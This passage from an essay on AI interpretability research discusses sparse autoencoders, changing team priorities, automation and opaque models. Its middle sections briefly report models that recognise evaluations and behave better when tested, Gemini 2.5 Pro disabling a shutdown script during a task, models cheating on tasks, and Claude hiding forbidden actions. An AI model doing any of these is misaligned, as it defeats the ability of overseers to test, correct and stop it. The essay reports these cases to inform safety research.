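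A classifier can perform worse when it is limited to readable features. Suppose the average activations for harmful and harmless requests differ by (3, 4). A probe can point along that difference, where the averages are 5 apart. If the dictionary's features point along (1, 0) and (0, 1), the averages are at most 4 apart for a classifier that uses only one feature. The classifier also can't use anything the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

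The autoencoders also did poorly at "unlearning", which means removing chosen knowledge from a model. They were better at finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as the features for known and unknown names in Gemma. The team concluded that autoencoders are good for exploration, but that a researcher who already knows what to study should build a set of labelled examples. It gave autoencoders a lower priority because the results did not justify the amount of work going into them.

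Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic tested it and found a misalignment rate of 0%, apparently because the model had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a vector associated with being evaluated, the rate rose to about 8%. They had made the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders gave no better result. Nanda, Engels and colleagues cite this as an example of useful work that required very little understanding of the model.

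These results are evidence against one kind of dictionary, tested on tasks that people had defined in advance. They do not measure how much anyone understands, since a probe can be accurate without explaining anything.

### Why two leading teams changed direction

On 1 December 2025 the DeepMind team announced that it had given up the goal of complete reverse-engineering. Its members were disappointed with the progress that they and others had made. They saw no sign that the errors of learned dictionaries would disappear. Backup components, like the spare name movers in GPT-2, make it hard to interpret the effect of removing any one part. Models that are readable by design remain too expensive. Models now reach answers through long written reasoning, random sampling and repeated use of tools, so even a perfect account of one run of the network would cover only a small part of what happens.

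The team also changed its approach because newer models offer more important behaviour to study than GPT-2 did. They recognise tests, cheat on tasks and sometimes resist being shut down. The team now chooses a measurable task related to safety, such as finding a goal that other researchers have secretly trained into a model, and tries the simplest methods first.

In one study, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving math problems on a computer when it learned that it would be shut down before it could finish. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script. The researchers read its written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they added to the prompt that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied. They did not need to examine its activations, and they no longer believe that methods that do are inherently more rigorous.

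Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, summarised Nanda's view this way: the most ambitious vision of the field is probably dead.

Anthropic's team described a similar change a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them down into interpretable parts. Over the past year it has moved towards work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It is also looking for ways to describe a model's thinking at other levels of detail.

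Lindsey's first reason is need. Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it did so. A model's written reasoning may also become a less reliable guide to its thinking. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If models do more of their thinking in their activations, monitoring them will require reading those activations.

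The two teams arrived at similar programmes for different reasons. DeepMind's announcement partly reflects a judgement that full understanding is out of reach for now, while the pressures Lindsey describes would exist even if the older programme were going well. Neither reason is strong evidence about what is possible in the long run. Nanda, Engels and colleagues say they can't rule out success with more time and investment, and they call full reverse-engineering "one bet among several".

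### The case for continuing

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in 2025 that people might manage to understand AI systems before the systems become overwhelmingly powerful, and that they should try. A task-based approach leaves a gap that only deeper understanding could fill, because somebody has to choose the task, so it covers only dangers people have already imagined. Nanda, Engels and colleagues themselves give the example of a lie detector that does well on a benchmark because it detects explicit plans to lie, but misses real strategic deception. A complete account of a model's computation could, at least in principle, settle whether the model contains some other trigger, which no number of passed tests can do.

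Other critics think usefulness is the wrong standard for young research. An Alignment Forum commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* doubted that Newton or Darwin could have predicted the practical effects of their theories, least of all within ten years. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that studying a model's internals takes extra resources and that the new approach compares it with methods that don't need them, so the projects that survive will be those that improve a score, whether or not they help anyone understand the model.

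Defenders of the practical turn replied on the Alignment Forum that nearly all progress comes from modest steps. Nanda, Engels and colleagues do allow open-ended exploration if it ends with a test. Lindsey's team worked in much this way before it changed priorities, following its curiosity and using objective tasks mainly to check its findings. The remaining disagreement is about how long researchers should continue without such a check. DeepMind's team aims for signs of progress within two weeks, a standard that would probably have ended some of the work described in earlier sections.

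The newest argument for persisting is that AI can automate the work. If a person needed ten minutes to study a neuron, studying LaMDA's 4.2 million neurons would take 700,000 hours, or about 350 working years. A thousand AI agents working at the same speed day and night would finish in 29 days. Agents already write Goodfire's neuron descriptions, and Cammarata is optimistic partly because agents could run experiments at that scale.

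But LaMDA has almost 9 trillion pairs of neurons, and at ten minutes a pair the same thousand agents would need about 168,000 years. Most pairs surely don't matter, so the agents would need a good way to find the ones that do. Automation can therefore finish cataloguing a model's parts much sooner than it can explain how they interact. Somebody also has to check the results, because an agent can produce wrong explanations as quickly as right ones. Barez and colleagues discuss the governance concerns this raises and propose guardrails, including ways to combine automated analysis with human review.

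### Models with experts

Most explanations so far are of dense models, and mixture-of-experts models add several difficulties. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has about 72 million expert neurons, of which 1.3 million run for any one token. If its router spreads tokens evenly, each of the 384 routed experts in a layer receives one token in 64. A researcher therefore needs 64 times as much text to observe a neuron in one of these experts as often as a neuron in a dense layer.

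The router also complicates experiments. Suppose the top two candidates for the last of the six expert places have scores of 0.501 and 0.499. If removing a feature from an earlier layer lowers the higher score by 0.003, a different expert runs. The change in the answer then reflects both the loss of the feature and the switch of expert. Researchers can hold the choice of experts fixed, much as circuit tracing holds attention weights fixed, but their account then leaves out why those experts ran. Each layer has over 4 trillion possible sets of six experts, so nobody can study each set separately.

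Cammarata finds that neurons in mixture-of-experts models are about as easy to interpret as those in dense models. Even if he is right, understanding a neuron in an expert explains little about why the router selected that expert.

### Models that outsiders cannot inspect

The companies that sell access to the strongest models keep the weights private. Customers can only send and receive text, so for them the model really is a black box, as Henry puts it. The technology would allow closer study, but without the weights, independent researchers can apply probes, patching and circuit tracing only to open models, and have to assume that closed ones work similarly.

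Other groups have tested several of Anthropic's methods by repeating them on open models, but they cannot repeat the measurements on Claude. Outsiders know even less about models whose developers have published no such experiments. Without knowing the size of GPT-6 Astra, they could not calculate what share of it anyone had explained, even if they agreed on how to measure that.
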